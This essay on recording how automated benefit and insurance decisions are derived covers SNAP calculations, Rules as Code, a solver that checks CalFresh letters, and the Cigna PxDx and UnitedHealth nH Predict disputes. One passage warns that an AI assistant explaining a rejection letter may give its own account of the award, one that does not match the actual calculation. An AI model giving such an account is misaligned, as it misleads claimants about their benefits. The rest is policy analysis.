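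Cobbe and colleagues leave the format of the records to others. Brandes starts from what a reader needs to do with the record of one decision: explain the result, know its limits, repeat the decision and challenge it. From these uses Brandes derives ten questions, such as which material the decision rested on, who or what decided, and what the result does not establish. Combining these with Lonkar's fields and Cobbe and colleagues' advice on the "use" step gives a fairly short record. For the woman with the hospital stay it might look like this:

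| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output and time | Score 0.71, flag; 3 March, 10:42 |
| Status of the output | Recommendation to check the claim; not a finding of fraud |
| Inputs and their sources | Missed appointments: 3 (attendance log, read 3 March); recent move: yes (form of 12 January) |
| Missing facts | Reasons for absences: not collected |
| Rule or model, with version | Selection model 4.2; threshold 0.70 |
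| Legal source | The regulation that authorises the checks |
| Steps and intermediate values | −2.0 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Human action | Who reviewed the flag, what the screen showed, what the reviewer decided and why |
| Replay | Possible; the agency has archived version 4.2 and the inputs |
| Challenge | Where to send a correction, and on what grounds |

For a language model, the steps row would hold the prompt, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and the written reasoning. The replay row would show the settings and whether the result can vary between runs. If a person's judgment decided part of the result, Brandes would have the record show that nobody can repeat that part. Otherwise, a reader might assume that the whole result came from a calculation.

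The row for missing facts is probably the most valuable to the woman. It shows that the agency never asked why she was absent, which gives a reviewer an obvious question to put to her. (Benefit calculations and insurance claims need further fields of their own.)

Real records often fall well short of this. Brandes examined 25 notices in which online platforms gave their reasons for restricting content or accounts, as European law requires. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. Only two had any free text on why the matter needed a decision, what the result depended on, whether anyone could repeat it or how to challenge it. The counts are only suggestive, because a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked, and because content moderation isn't benefits work. But they show that an organisation can complete a required form and still give a reviewer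 little useful information.

The software should create the record when it makes the decision. If an agency writes the record after a complaint, the reader can't distinguish the real grounds from a justification invented later. Even a record made at the time comes from the organisation under review, so Brandes suggests comparing it with one that somebody else controls. In South Africa, the second record could be the bank's own log of the deposits it reported.

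## How could a benefits agency show reviewers the derivation?

For SNAP, a full derivation fits on one page. The formula is

benefit = maximum allotment − 0.3 × net income

and most of the work goes into net income, because a household can deduct part of its earnings, its child care and some of its housing costs before the 30% applies.

The example is a family of four in one of the 48 contiguous states, with no elderly or disabled members. They have $1,500 a month in wages and $550 in Social Security, as in USDA's worked example, and they pay $321 for child care and $1,000 for rent and utilities. The table uses the amounts USDA set from 1 October 2026. The section numbers come from the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations.

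| Line | Calculation | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross income | 1,500 + 550 | $2,050 | Wage slips, Social Security letter |
| Earned income deduction | 0.20 × 1,500 | $300 | § 273.9(d)(2) |
| Standard deduction | Table for four people | $229 | § 273.9(d)(1) |
| Dependent care deduction | Actual cost | $321 | § 273.9(d)(4) |
| Income after these deductions | 2,050 − 300 − 229 − 321 | $1,200 | |
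| Excess shelter deduction | 1,000 − half of 1,200 | $400 | § 273.9(d)(6)(ii) |
| Net income | 1,200 − 400 | $800 | |
| Expected contribution | 0.30 × 800 | $240 | § 273.10(e)(2) |
| Maximum allotment | Table for four people | $1,023 | § 273.10(e)(4) |
| Benefit | 1,023 − 240 | $783 | § 273.10(e)(2) |

The family's gross income is under the $3,575 limit, its net income is under the $2,750 limit, and its shelter deduction is under the $769 cap.

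Suppose the $400 shelter deduction is left out. Net income rises to $1,200, the expected contribution rises to $360, and the benefit falls to $663, which is $120 a month too little. The $663 doesn't look wrong, because it is the correct award for a family with the same income and child care costs but housing costs of $600 or less. The family still passes both income tests, so no automatic limit would stop the award either.

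A derivation record would contain the line "excess shelter deduction: $0", and the entry beside it would tell the reviewer what to do:

- **Housing costs on file: $1,000.** The software had the figure and didn't use it, so the reviewer can correct the award at once.
- **Housing costs on file: none.** Nobody entered a figure, so the reviewer should ask the family what it pays.
- **Housing costs reported: $1,000, proof not received.** The caseworker left the amount out on purpose, and the reviewer should check whether the proof has arrived since, or whether the agency needed it at all.

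The intermediate values also show how much an error changes the benefit. If the software overstates this family's Social Security by $100, the benefit falls by $45, because the extra income also shrinks the shelter deduction by $50. Overstating wages by $100 lowers the benefit by $36. For a family with no shelter deduction, the same errors would lower the benefit by $30 and $24.

Massachusetts DTA's *SNAP Calculation Page Example*, a mock-up of a notice page last updated in 2015, lists an invented family's pay slips, the monthly average that the agency took from them, and each expense and deduction. The mock-up also contains two mistakes. It gives the maximum for five people as $793 in one place and $750 in another, and it describes $149.88 as 30% of $558.60 when it is 30% of $499.60. A reader with a calculator can find both, and can see that the award would be $643 instead of $600 if $793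 were right. Nobody could find either mistake if the page gave only the final amount. Federal regulations require an approval notice to state the amount and dates of the award, but not the calculation.

### Rules written as code

An agency can produce such a record automatically if its software keeps the rules in a form that lawyers can follow. A movement called Rules as Code wants governments to write legislation in executable form while they are still drafting it, as Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, explain. The shelter deduction might look like this:

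- name: excess shelter deduction
- source: § 273.9(d)(6)(ii)
- formula: housing costs − 0.5 × income after other deductions
- lower limit: 0
- upper limit: 769, unless a member is elderly or disabled

Before the program can calculate the benefit, it has to calculate net income, which depends on the shelter deduction, which depends on housing costs. If the program saves the name, value and source of each item as it goes, the saved list is a trace of the calculation. Adding the inputs' origins turns the trace into a derivation record.

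Two French projects work roughly this way. OpenFisca is an open-source engine in which each formula can carry a reference to the law behind it, and each rate or threshold has the date from which it applies. It can also return a trace of a calculation. France used it for Mes Aides, a public website where people could estimate which benefits they might claim. Those estimates weren't binding, and an agency that issues awards needs more certainty that the code is right. Catala is a programming language from Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Programmers write the code beneath each passage of the legal text, so that a lawyer can check the code against the law. Statutes usually state a general rule and then its exceptions, and Catala code can be written the same way. The shelter cap would be the general rule, and the exemption for elderly and disabled people would be an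 exception. Catala's developers have used it to encode French housing benefits.

Linking each line to a provision is difficult because SNAP's numbers are spread across different documents. The regulation still lists the shelter cap as $340, the amount for 2001, and provides for the department to adjust it every year. The $769 figure comes from a memo. States also choose among options, such as whether to deduct child support payments or exclude them from income. A programmer who encoded only the regulation would get many awards wrong, so a useful record has to cite the memo and the state's choice as well.

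Even the standard deduction is calculated from other figures. For a family of four, it is 8.31% of the $2,750 net income limit, or $228.53, rounded up to $229. For households of one to three people, the calculation gives less than the legal minimum of $217, so they get the minimum. A caseworker only needs to know which year's table the software used, but an auditor might want to check how the figures in the table were calculated.

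Some apparent conflicts between sources don't affect the award. In its example, USDA rounds the 30% figure up to a whole dollar before subtracting it from the maximum. Kansas's benefits agency, DCF, tells its staff to subtract first and then drop the cents. Both methods give the same result because the maximum is always a whole number.

Judgment is a harder problem. The regulation counts future income if the household and the agency are "reasonably certain" that it will arrive, and it tells the agency to stop averaging self-employment income after a "substantial" change in business. A California hearing decision that Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla reproduce shows what this means in practice. The county expected a man to work 14 hours a week at $12 an hour:

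- two weeks' pay: 12 × 14 × 2 = 336
- monthly pay: 336 × 2.167 = 728.11

The 2.167 is the average number of two-week periods in a month. A computer can do both calculations perfectly, but the 14 hours is a person's estimate, and an estimate of 10 hours would make the monthly figure $520.08. At best, the code can stop here, ask an official for the number, and store who gave it and on what evidence. Replacing "reasonably certain" with a formula, such as the average of the last eight weeks, would produce a neater record but would also change the rule.

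### Checking the stated reason against the rules

Agencies that can't rewrite their software might still check the letters it produces. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built a system that does this for CalFresh, California's branch of SNAP. It works in three steps:

1. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translates each provision of the state's manual into a logical rule and stores it with its section number. One rule is "if gross income exceeds the limit for the household's size, the applicant is not eligible".
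2. The model translates the agency's stated reason into the same vocabulary, and other software extracts the facts of the case, such as income and household size.
3. A solver, which is a program that looks for a way to make a set of statements true together, tests the rules, the facts, the reason and the outcome. If it finds none, it returns a small group of rules that cause the conflict.

In the worked case, the county ended a man's benefits because his wages and unemployment pay came to $2,678.41, which it said was over the limit. The solver found no conflict. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the stated reason, the solver found a contradiction and traced it to the income provision.

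They repeated this with 50 contested cases from the state's public register of hearing decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. Each case appeared once with its real outcome and once with the outcome reversed. The solver gave the expected answer every time in four of the categories and 90% of the time for student status. It was less precise when listing the provisions responsible for an outcome. The F1 score for this is 1 when the list contains only the right provision, and it falls as wrong ones are added. It ranged from 0.83 for citizenship to 0.51 for income. If the right provision was always on the list, a score of 0.51 means the list typically had about three provisions, which would still save a lawyer some reading.

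The high accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the study created all its inconsistent cases by reversing the outcome. If a letter approved a claim because the income was too high, a caseworker would probably notice the error without a solver. Agencies' real mistakes are more likely to involve a wrong figure or an exception that nobody applied, which the study didn't test.

The published income rule makes people over the limit ineligible, but it doesn't make people under it eligible, so denying a man who earns $1,000 doesn't contradict it. The system would catch that denial only if it also checked the claim "income exceeds the limit" against his income. Reviewers can't tell from reversed outcomes whether it does this reliably.

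The hearing decision in the worked case mentions two gross income limits, $1,354 under the ordinary rules and $2,082 under a more generous state option. The county's final comparison used $1,354, while the researchers' version of the case used $2,082. This man's income was over both limits, but the choice would matter for someone with an income of $1,700. A reader could tell which limit the county had applied if the letter gave the number, but not from the sentence "gross income exceeds the gross income limit" alone.

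Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla note that a conflict shows that the stated reason fails to justify the outcome, though the outcome may be right for some other reason. They also accept that logical rules can't capture the discretionary parts of welfare law. A letter can also pass the check when the outcome is wrong, which matters more to the family of four. "We counted income of $2,050 and allowed the standard deduction" is consistent with the law, so a letter containing it could pass while the family went on losing $120 a month. The system is best suited to screening letters before they go out. Because so many SNAP notices are inaccurate, even a crude screen could be worth running.

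### Deciding sampled cases again

In SNAP's quality control, auditors decide a random sample of cases again, starting from the household instead of the letter. Because they interview the family themselves, they can discover the $1,000 in housing costs even if no one recorded it.

They then code each error by where it arose and how (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). For the family of four, the error would be coded under "shelter deduction". The cause might be "information not reported" if the family never mentioned its rent, or "reported information disregarded or not applied" if it did. Other codes cover arithmetic mistakes, data entry errors, programming errors and errors in a mass change, such as the annual update of the tables. An auditor can establish from the family's facts alone that $663 is wrong. But to choose the right cause, she has to know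 what the agency had on file and what the software did with it, which a derivation record would show.

Quality control also leaves out small errors. It counts a wrong payment only if the difference exceeds a threshold, which was $56 in fiscal 2024. The missing $120 would count. But suppose the October update had changed the deductions and missed the maximum allotment, leaving it at last year's $994 for four people. Every family of that size would get $29 a month too little, and under the 2024 threshold that error alone would not make any of their cases count. A reviewer could find the error from a single record that showed "maximum allotment: $994, table for fiscal 2026".

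### What AI can't find in a case file

Quality control finds errors after the family has been paid the wrong amount for a while. Some states are starting to have an experienced worker check cases before the benefits go out. They don't have the staff to check every case thoroughly, so they have to choose what to check. Chohlas-Wood compares two ways of choosing. A risk model can rank cases by how likely they are to contain an error, without indicating where it might be. A language model can read the file and flag specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a pay slip.

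The comparison is a simulation in which no AI read any case files. Chohlas-Wood took the errors that auditors had recorded in fiscal 2024 and used the cause codes to decide which ones AI could in principle detect. Data entry errors counted as detectable because the original document would be in the file, while income from a job the applicant never disclosed did not, because nothing in the file would point to it. A program could detect the error in the housing costs if the family wrote "$1,000" on its form and a caseworker overlooked it, but no program could find the error from the file if the family never mentioned the costs.

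The simulation assumed that AI would flag 80% of the detectable errors, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that a reviewer would correct 80% of the real errors among the flags checked. Under the first and third assumptions, at most 64% of detectable errors get corrected (0.80 × 0.80).

Twenty-seven jurisdictions started at or above the 6% error rate at which states must begin sharing the cost of benefits. Flags alone brought 19 below that rate, the risk model 25, and a combination of the two 26. Where both the risk model and the combination succeeded, the risk model typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time. In Massachusetts, the error rate was still above 6% after all the errors AI could detect had been found. When Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI could also detect unreported information, flags alone succeeded in all 27 jurisdictions, so information missing from the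 case file accounts for much of the difference between flags and the other methods.

The reviewers' 80% correction rate is an assumption. Checking a flag takes five minutes in the simulation, so an hour's work corrects about 7.7 errors (12 × 0.80 × 0.80). An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, so an hour's work corrects three parts if all six checked contain errors, and fewer otherwise. Much of the cost advantage therefore comes from these assumptions. Chohlas-Wood varied the figures, and the combination remained cheaper in most places. But 80% could be optimistic, since Park and colleagues' readers missed many outright contradictions even with no queue of cases waiting.

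In the simulation of the combined method, reviewers of a flagged case check only the flags, so a family with a trivial mismatch in its file would lose the wider check that might have prompted someone to ask about rent. A state could avoid this by asking more questions about flagged cases, but that might well take more staff time, since the alternative ordering that Chohlas-Wood tried generally corrected fewer errors for the same staff time. The simulation leaves out wrongful denials and the delays that extra checks cause.

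### Reasoning that the software doesn't offer

A record can also be incomplete because of how the software collects it. The Social Security Administration, which runs the main US disability benefits, requires its examiners to use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) for initial decisions. According to *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026), eCAT leads the examiner through the five-step legal test with a series of screens and required fields. It then generates a standard explanation, which judges read if the claimant appeals.

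In principle, this is close to what advocates of derivation records want, since every case comes with a structured account of the examiner's steps. But Talbert worries about legally permitted lines of reasoning that the screens don't offer. Examiners can't easily enter them, so they don't appear in the explanation, and a judge reading it can't tell whether the examiner considered and rejected an argument or never had the option.

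The article's example is a change to version 9.0 of the software, which stopped examiners from "inadvertently" using one medical-vocational rule to direct a decision. The agency left the regulation itself unchanged. This shows that a software setting can control how officials apply a rule, but it is weak evidence of harm, because "inadvertently" suggests that the agency was preventing a mistake and Talbert doesn't report how many decisions changed. A clearer case comes from immigration detention, where Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the "release" recommendation from its risk assessment tool. One study estimated that this halved releases. Talbert concedes that this example is stronger, because the agency removed an outcome and not just a way of reasoning.

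SNAP software could hide a choice in the same way. Many states use a standard allowance for utility bills, but a household can claim its actual costs instead unless the state has made the allowance compulsory. If the caseworker's screen had only a tick box for the allowance, a family whose actual costs were $150 a month higher than the allowance would lose up to $45 in benefit. The record would accurately show "standard utility allowance: applied", and a reviewer would have no reason to ask about the alternative.

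Talbert wants agencies to disclose how such tools order the steps and restrict the options, and to consider public notice and comment before making changes that affect outcomes. The record could also store the options the official saw on screen and include a field for reasons that fit none of them. When many officials enter the same reason in that field, the agency knows that the screen lacks an option. The agency could also give a few examiners some closed cases on paper and compare their reasoning with what the software recorded.

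### What each reader would see

The caseworker, the appeal officer and the claimant need different parts of the derivation. One stored record could supply all three.

| Reader | What the screen or letter shows | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Each input beside the document it came from, with zero and blank deductions at the top | Ask the family, correct an input and see the new amount before signing |
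| Appeal officer | The whole record as it stood on the day of the decision, with rule versions, legal sources, notes of any judgment and the options on screen | Replay the decision, change an input, and decide again with new evidence |
| Claimant | The calculation in about ten lines, including deductions that the agency did not give and why | Correct a fact, repeat the sum, or ask for a hearing |

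The caseworker's screen puts the zeros first because omissions are harder to notice than wrong statements. It should probably also show her the wage slip before the proposed award, so that she reads the evidence before seeing the software's answer. She doesn't need the legal sources for most cases, and displaying them all would make the screen take longer to read.

USDA tells claimants that a hearing can't change SNAP's laws or regulations but can make sure that the agency decided the case correctly. To check this, the appeal officer has to compare the software's version of a rule with the legal text. She also needs the versions of the software's rules, the legal text and the tables that applied to the disputed award. A claimant has 90 days to request a hearing, so a family that disputes an award from September may get its hearing after the October update, when the current tables would give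 a different answer.

Claimants know things about their households that nobody at the agency does. The Massachusetts page lists "Heat or air conditioning: No" among the expenses, so a mother who pays for her own heating can see the mistake. Correcting it could increase her utility allowance. A charity or legal adviser can help her check the calculation. Hunger Solutions New York's *SNAP Budget Worksheet* (2025) sets it out in numbered lines, from income to the estimated benefit. If an official letter used the same lines, she could compare the two and look for the first number that differs.

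More detail can also make a letter harder to read. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people whom SNAP had rejected at least once, showed them a sample rejection letter and let them question an AI assistant about it. They describe real decision letters as full of complicated language and calculations, and the officials and charity staff who advised them wanted explanations that a ten-year-old could read. Nine of the ten participants had a degree, so other applicants may struggle more with the letters. But Jo and colleagues also warn that people may trust such an assistant too much, since participants often preferred either the AI or a caseworker without clear evidence of how well each performs. An agency that offers an assistant should therefore have it explain the lines of the stored record and print those lines next to its answer.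 If the assistant produces its own account of the award instead, that account may not match the calculation.

### Adding records to an old system

An agency with modern rule software could start producing these records fairly soon. This is harder with old systems, particularly those that keep only the latest value of each field. If a caseworker changes a claimant's housing costs from $0 to $1,000 in June, nobody can tell in July what figure the system held in March. So the agency should start by saving a dated copy of the inputs, the result and the software version whenever it issues a decision. Programmers can do this without understanding the old code, and the agency permanently loses information each month it waits.

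The agency can then write a separate calculator from the current rules and run it on the saved inputs. The ten lines for the family of four are a good part of the work, though adding the rules for students, self-employed people, elderly and disabled members and the state's own options would take much longer. When the two systems produce different results, someone investigates. If the results differ by $29 for every family of four, the cause is probably an old table.

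The comparison has to use the inputs the old system held, even when they are wrong. For example, the $214 award was correct only because two mistakes cancelled out. If an auditor enters the mother's true income into the new calculator, it also produces $214, and both mistakes stay hidden. If the auditor enters the misread income that was on file, it produces $216, and the $2 difference reveals the old deduction. The record should also label the new calculator's steps as a recalculation, because they are not the steps that produced the award.

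Before each October's update, the agency could run a fixed set of invented families through both systems and compare the results with awards worked out by hand. This would catch a missed table before it affected a real household.

Neither calculator will detect a missing fact. With no housing costs on file, both would award the family of four $663. To catch this error, the agency needs a much simpler addition: a daily list of cases with zero housing costs and a caseworker who phones those families before the awards go out.

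## How could an insurer show reviewers the derivation?

When an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds, it makes a judgment about one patient, and many American states require by law that a company doctor review that judgment. Insurers, patients and journalists disagree about how much those doctors see. The best-documented disputes concern PxDx, which Cigna uses for routine tests, and nH Predict, which UnitedHealth uses for stays in nursing facilities.

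### What Cigna's doctors saw

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a list of tests and treatments, along with the illnesses for which Cigna will pay for each one. Software compares a claim with the list and marks it for refusal if the two don't match. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, they refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would take roughly 40 hours at this speed.

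Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and that, because the review comes after treatment, nobody goes without care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, but defended PxDx as a cheap way to refuse claims the company had a right to refuse.

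The documents and interviews are fairly strong evidence, but no court has made the same findings. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna members sued in California, accusing the company of breaking a state rule that requires a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 a group of members asked the court to let the case go ahead on behalf of 3 million people.

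PxDx is a very simple rule engine, so the derivation of a refusal would fit on one line, with the test, the diagnosis on the claim, the diagnoses on Cigna's list and the date of the list. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test for vitamin D deficiency because his bones hurt. Cigna refused to pay the $350, saying the test was not medically necessary. If the refusal letter had included that line, he could have seen whether his own doctor had left out a diagnosis or Cigna's list was too narrow.

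He appealed without knowing this. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the test is used to find one. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the medical file and found the test justified. The line from the list would have explained the refusal, but a reviewer could find that it was wrong only by reading that file.

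### What UnitedHealth's doctors saw

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages stays in skilled nursing facilities, where many patients go for nursing or rehabilitation after leaving the hospital. nH Predict uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long a patient will stay, how much she will recover and where she will go next.

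UnitedHealth Group gives its account in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't refuse it. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 doctors. Only these doctors can refuse care, and they do so without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use nH Predict's forecast to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose when to review the case.

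The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, disputes this. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, summarises the complaint that his estate and others filed in 2023. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation until, according to the complaint, the algorithm determined that he was finished. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. The newsletter also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast. That is about four hours on a 17-day stay, so the target presumably applied to an average over many patients. Even so, it would give a coordinator whose patients were recovering slowly a reason to look for stays to shorten.

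The suit's best-known figure, a "90% error rate", is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, though people often take it for the share of forecasts that were wrong. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If that means 0.2% of refusals, then 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 were wrong. The newsletter also reports that federal investigators found that about 95% of appealed refusals of skilled nursing stays ended in approval, as did 97% of those naviHealth had handled. These are good odds for anyone considering an appeal, but the two-point gap is little reason to think that naviHealth's refusals were much worse than other companies'.

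A Senate subcommittee's staff reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled since it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as nH Predict's forecasts, so the rise doesn't show how much the software contributed.

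The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not decided whether nH Predict determines coverage. In February 2025 it dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but kept those based on the insurance contract. UnitedHealth had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the case is now about who made them, not whether Lokken needed more care. That limits what his estate can see. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to disclose documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. But she let the company withhold the tool's data, rules, source code and medical guidelines because she was not persuaded that they mattered to a contract claim. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September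 records that the plaintiffs had until 14 October to disclose their experts.

Even if UnitedHealth's account is right, the forecast can affect patients by influencing when their stays are reviewed. Suppose each review has a 5% chance of wrongly ending a stay. If the reviews are independent, the risk is about 10% (1 − 0.95²) for a patient who has two reviews and about 19% for one who has four. They probably aren't independent, since several reviewers may rely on the same misleading notes. A derivation record that started on the day of the refusal would miss this effect, so the record should include the reason for the review date and the forecast that the coordinator saw when choosing it.

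### Why an accurate forecast may be no reason to refuse

Suppose that nH Predict forecasts a stay of 17 days for a woman with a broken hip. The figure is invented, and so are the following ones. Of 100 similar patients, 70 stay for 14 days and 30 stay for 24:

- average stay: (70 × 14 + 30 × 24) ÷ 100 = 17

The forecast is exactly right on average. But if the insurer stops paying on day 17, the 70 patients who have already left are unaffected, and the other 30 each lose seven days of coverage. An accurate average can still be too short for every patient the cut-off affects, because anyone still in the facility on day 17 has already outlasted it.

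An insurer could reply that some of the 30 no longer need skilled care and are still there because the facility earns money for each day they stay. That is a good reason to review the 30 cases on day 17, but the insurer still has to find out which patients no longer need the care. Medicare covers the stay of someone who needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and who, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient in such a facility. The insurer can learn very little about whether this woman can climb her own stairs from the fact that 70 other people went home on day 14. Under federal regulations, a patient's potential to recover is also not the deciding factor, since she may need skilled care to keep her condition from getting worse. So a forecast that she will make little progress is not a reason to refuse coverage either.

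The forecast can also be self-fulfilling. If an insurer used 17 days as a cut-off, the records would show the 30 longer stays as 17-day stays, and the next version of the model would be trained on those records. It would then predict about 15 days, since (70 × 14 + 30 × 17) ÷ 100 = 14.9, and its predictions would look more accurate than before.

In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, said in guidance to insurers that a plan may use software to predict the length of a stay but can't end the stay on the prediction alone. The plan has to reassess the patient first.

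### A record of the case on day 17

The woman's record could have one row for each coverage criterion. In this invented example, section numbers refer to the federal regulations on skilled nursing care and page numbers to her medical file.

| Criterion | Evidence and page | Software's finding | Rule and version | What a clinician must judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She needs skilled nursing or therapy | Therapist's note, p. 28: loses her balance on stairs without a therapist's support | Met | § 409.33; check 2.1 | Could an aide supervise the exercises safely? |
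| She needs it daily | Therapy log, p. 31: four sessions this week | Not met: five required | § 409.34; check 1.4 | Why did she miss a session, and does the gap matter? |
| In practice, she can get it only in a facility | Social worker's note, p. 36: lives alone, 14 steps to the front door | Unclear | § 409.35; check 2.0 | Is daily therapy at home available and safe? |
| The care is reasonable and necessary | Care plan, p. 12; progress note, p. 29 | Met | Medicare Benefit Policy Manual, chapter 8, § 30; check 3.2 | Do the amount and length of therapy suit her condition? |

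The software recommends refusal because she had four sessions and the rule requires five. The doctor reviewing the case sees that the therapy log is blank for Wednesday and finds the nurse's note for that day, which records that a physician suspended the session because the woman was exhausted. The regulation allows a break of a day or two for such a reason if discharging her for that time would be impractical, so the daily criterion is met. The doctor has also found a fault in check 1.4. It counts sessions but ignores the exception, so the software will recommend the wrong result for other patients who miss a session because they are ill.

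A doctor who saw only a forecast of 17 days would have no particular reason to look at Wednesday.

The last column lists the judgments that the insurer's software should leave to a named clinician, just as SNAP software would leave an official to estimate someone's working hours. If the insurer's software filled in "available and safe" because a nearby agency offers home therapy, the record would look complete even though nobody had decided whether the woman would be safe at home.

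Lonkar wants document records to show whether information is missing, illegible, ambiguous or not applicable. In a claim, "No therapy note" might mean that the woman had no therapy, or that the facility hasn't yet sent page 28. Lonkar would also record whether a reviewer corrected a machine's error, accepted one, changed a correct result or passed an uncertain case to someone else. An insurer could find this out by having a second doctor decide a sample of cases again.

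The forecast belongs on a separate line because it isn't a coverage criterion. The line might read "planning forecast: 17 days; model version; seen by the coordinator on day 3; not shown to the doctor". A log like this would have narrowed the dispute about UnitedHealth considerably, though a coordinator could still have mentioned the number to a doctor by phone. The insurer could also test whether the forecast influences doctors by giving them copies of some closed cases, half with a forecast of 17 days and half with 27. If the doctors refused more of the cases marked 17, the forecast would be affecting their decisions, whether or not they thought they relied on it.

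Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* lists what an insurer has to keep, besides the medical file, to replay a decision later: the member's eligibility, the provider's contract, the payment rates, the policy and the rule version, all as they stood on the day of the decision. She writes that most insurers can show that somebody looked at a refusal, but far fewer can show the data and rules it was based on. She gives no figures for this, and her article comes from CureIS Healthcare, which sells software to health plans.

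The patient should get the four rows as well. UnitedHealth says that a member whose stay is ending receives a standard notice, and gets the detailed explanation only if she appeals. The woman's daughter may remember why nobody came for her mother on Wednesday, but she won't know that it matters until the family has decided to appeal.

### What American rules require

Four sets of rules illustrate how much of this an insurer already has to do.

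| Rules | Qualified reviewer? | Evidence about the individual? | View of the derivation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage regulations | Yes, for medical refusals | Yes | Partial: public coverage criteria, and a detailed explanation on appeal |
| WISeR, in traditional Medicare | Yes, for refusals | Yes, from the records that the provider sends | No, only the reasons for a refusal |
| California's SB 1120 | Yes | Yes | Only for regulators, who may inspect the software |
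| Arizona's HB 2175 | Yes, a medical director | Yes, through individual review | No |

Under the Medicare Advantage regulations, a plan must consider the patient's medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review any refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it. Where Medicare's own criteria are incomplete, a plan may add internal ones, but it must publish them with the supporting evidence. So the woman's doctor could look up the rule about daily therapy. The regulations don't entitle him to see that the software counted four sessions, though the plan may choose to include this in its explanation.

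WISeR is a federal experiment in traditional Medicare, where the government is the insurer. It began on 1 January 2026 in six states. The Contrarian describes it as an AI programme that screens certain services before treatment or payment, with contractors who earn a share of the savings from their refusals. Under CMS's published design, the contractors apply Medicare's existing coverage rules, a licensed clinician must confirm each refusal, and the contractors' pay also depends on measures of quality. The clinician still works for a company that earns more when Medicare pays less. To tell whether this affects the results, someone outside the company would need to see how the software and the clinician reached a refusal, which a letter with reasons doesn't show.

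California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the most specific about software. A tool must consider the patient's own clinical circumstances and may not base its determination solely on data about a group. The word "solely" leaves some room for argument, because nH Predict also uses facts about the individual to find similar patients. But the law also forbids software to refuse care on medical grounds and reserves that decision for a physician or another competent professional. State regulators may inspect the tool, but the doctor who signs the refusal and the patient have no such right. Federal law also prevents the statute from applying to Medicare Advantage plans and employers that insure their own staff.

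Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. Knight says it requires a medical director to review each medical refusal individually, exercise independent judgment and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. She concludes that an insurer must be able to show what information was available and why it led to the decision. That would be a sensible way to prove compliance, but the duty she describes doesn't require it, because a director could meet that duty without keeping any record of the reasoning.

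All four require a qualified person, but experience with PxDx suggests that this isn't enough. Many states already required doctors to review medical refusals when Cigna's doctors were signing them in batches. A former executive who helped conceive the system told ProPublica that the company's lawyers had approved it, but Maryland's insurance regulator said that a director who merely rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. A regulator could settle such a disagreement much more easily with a log of what each doctor opened before signing.

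### Showing how a premium came about

Prices are easier to trace than medical judgments. A car insurer typically starts from a base rate and multiplies it by a factor for each relevant fact about the driver. For example:

- base rate: 500
- district: 500 × 1.2 = 600
- low mileage: 600 × 0.9 = 540
- accident record: 540 × 1.5 = 810

The driver gets a bill for $810, which looks plausible. If her accident factor should have been 1.1, the premium would be $540 × 1.1, or $594, so the bill is $216 too high.

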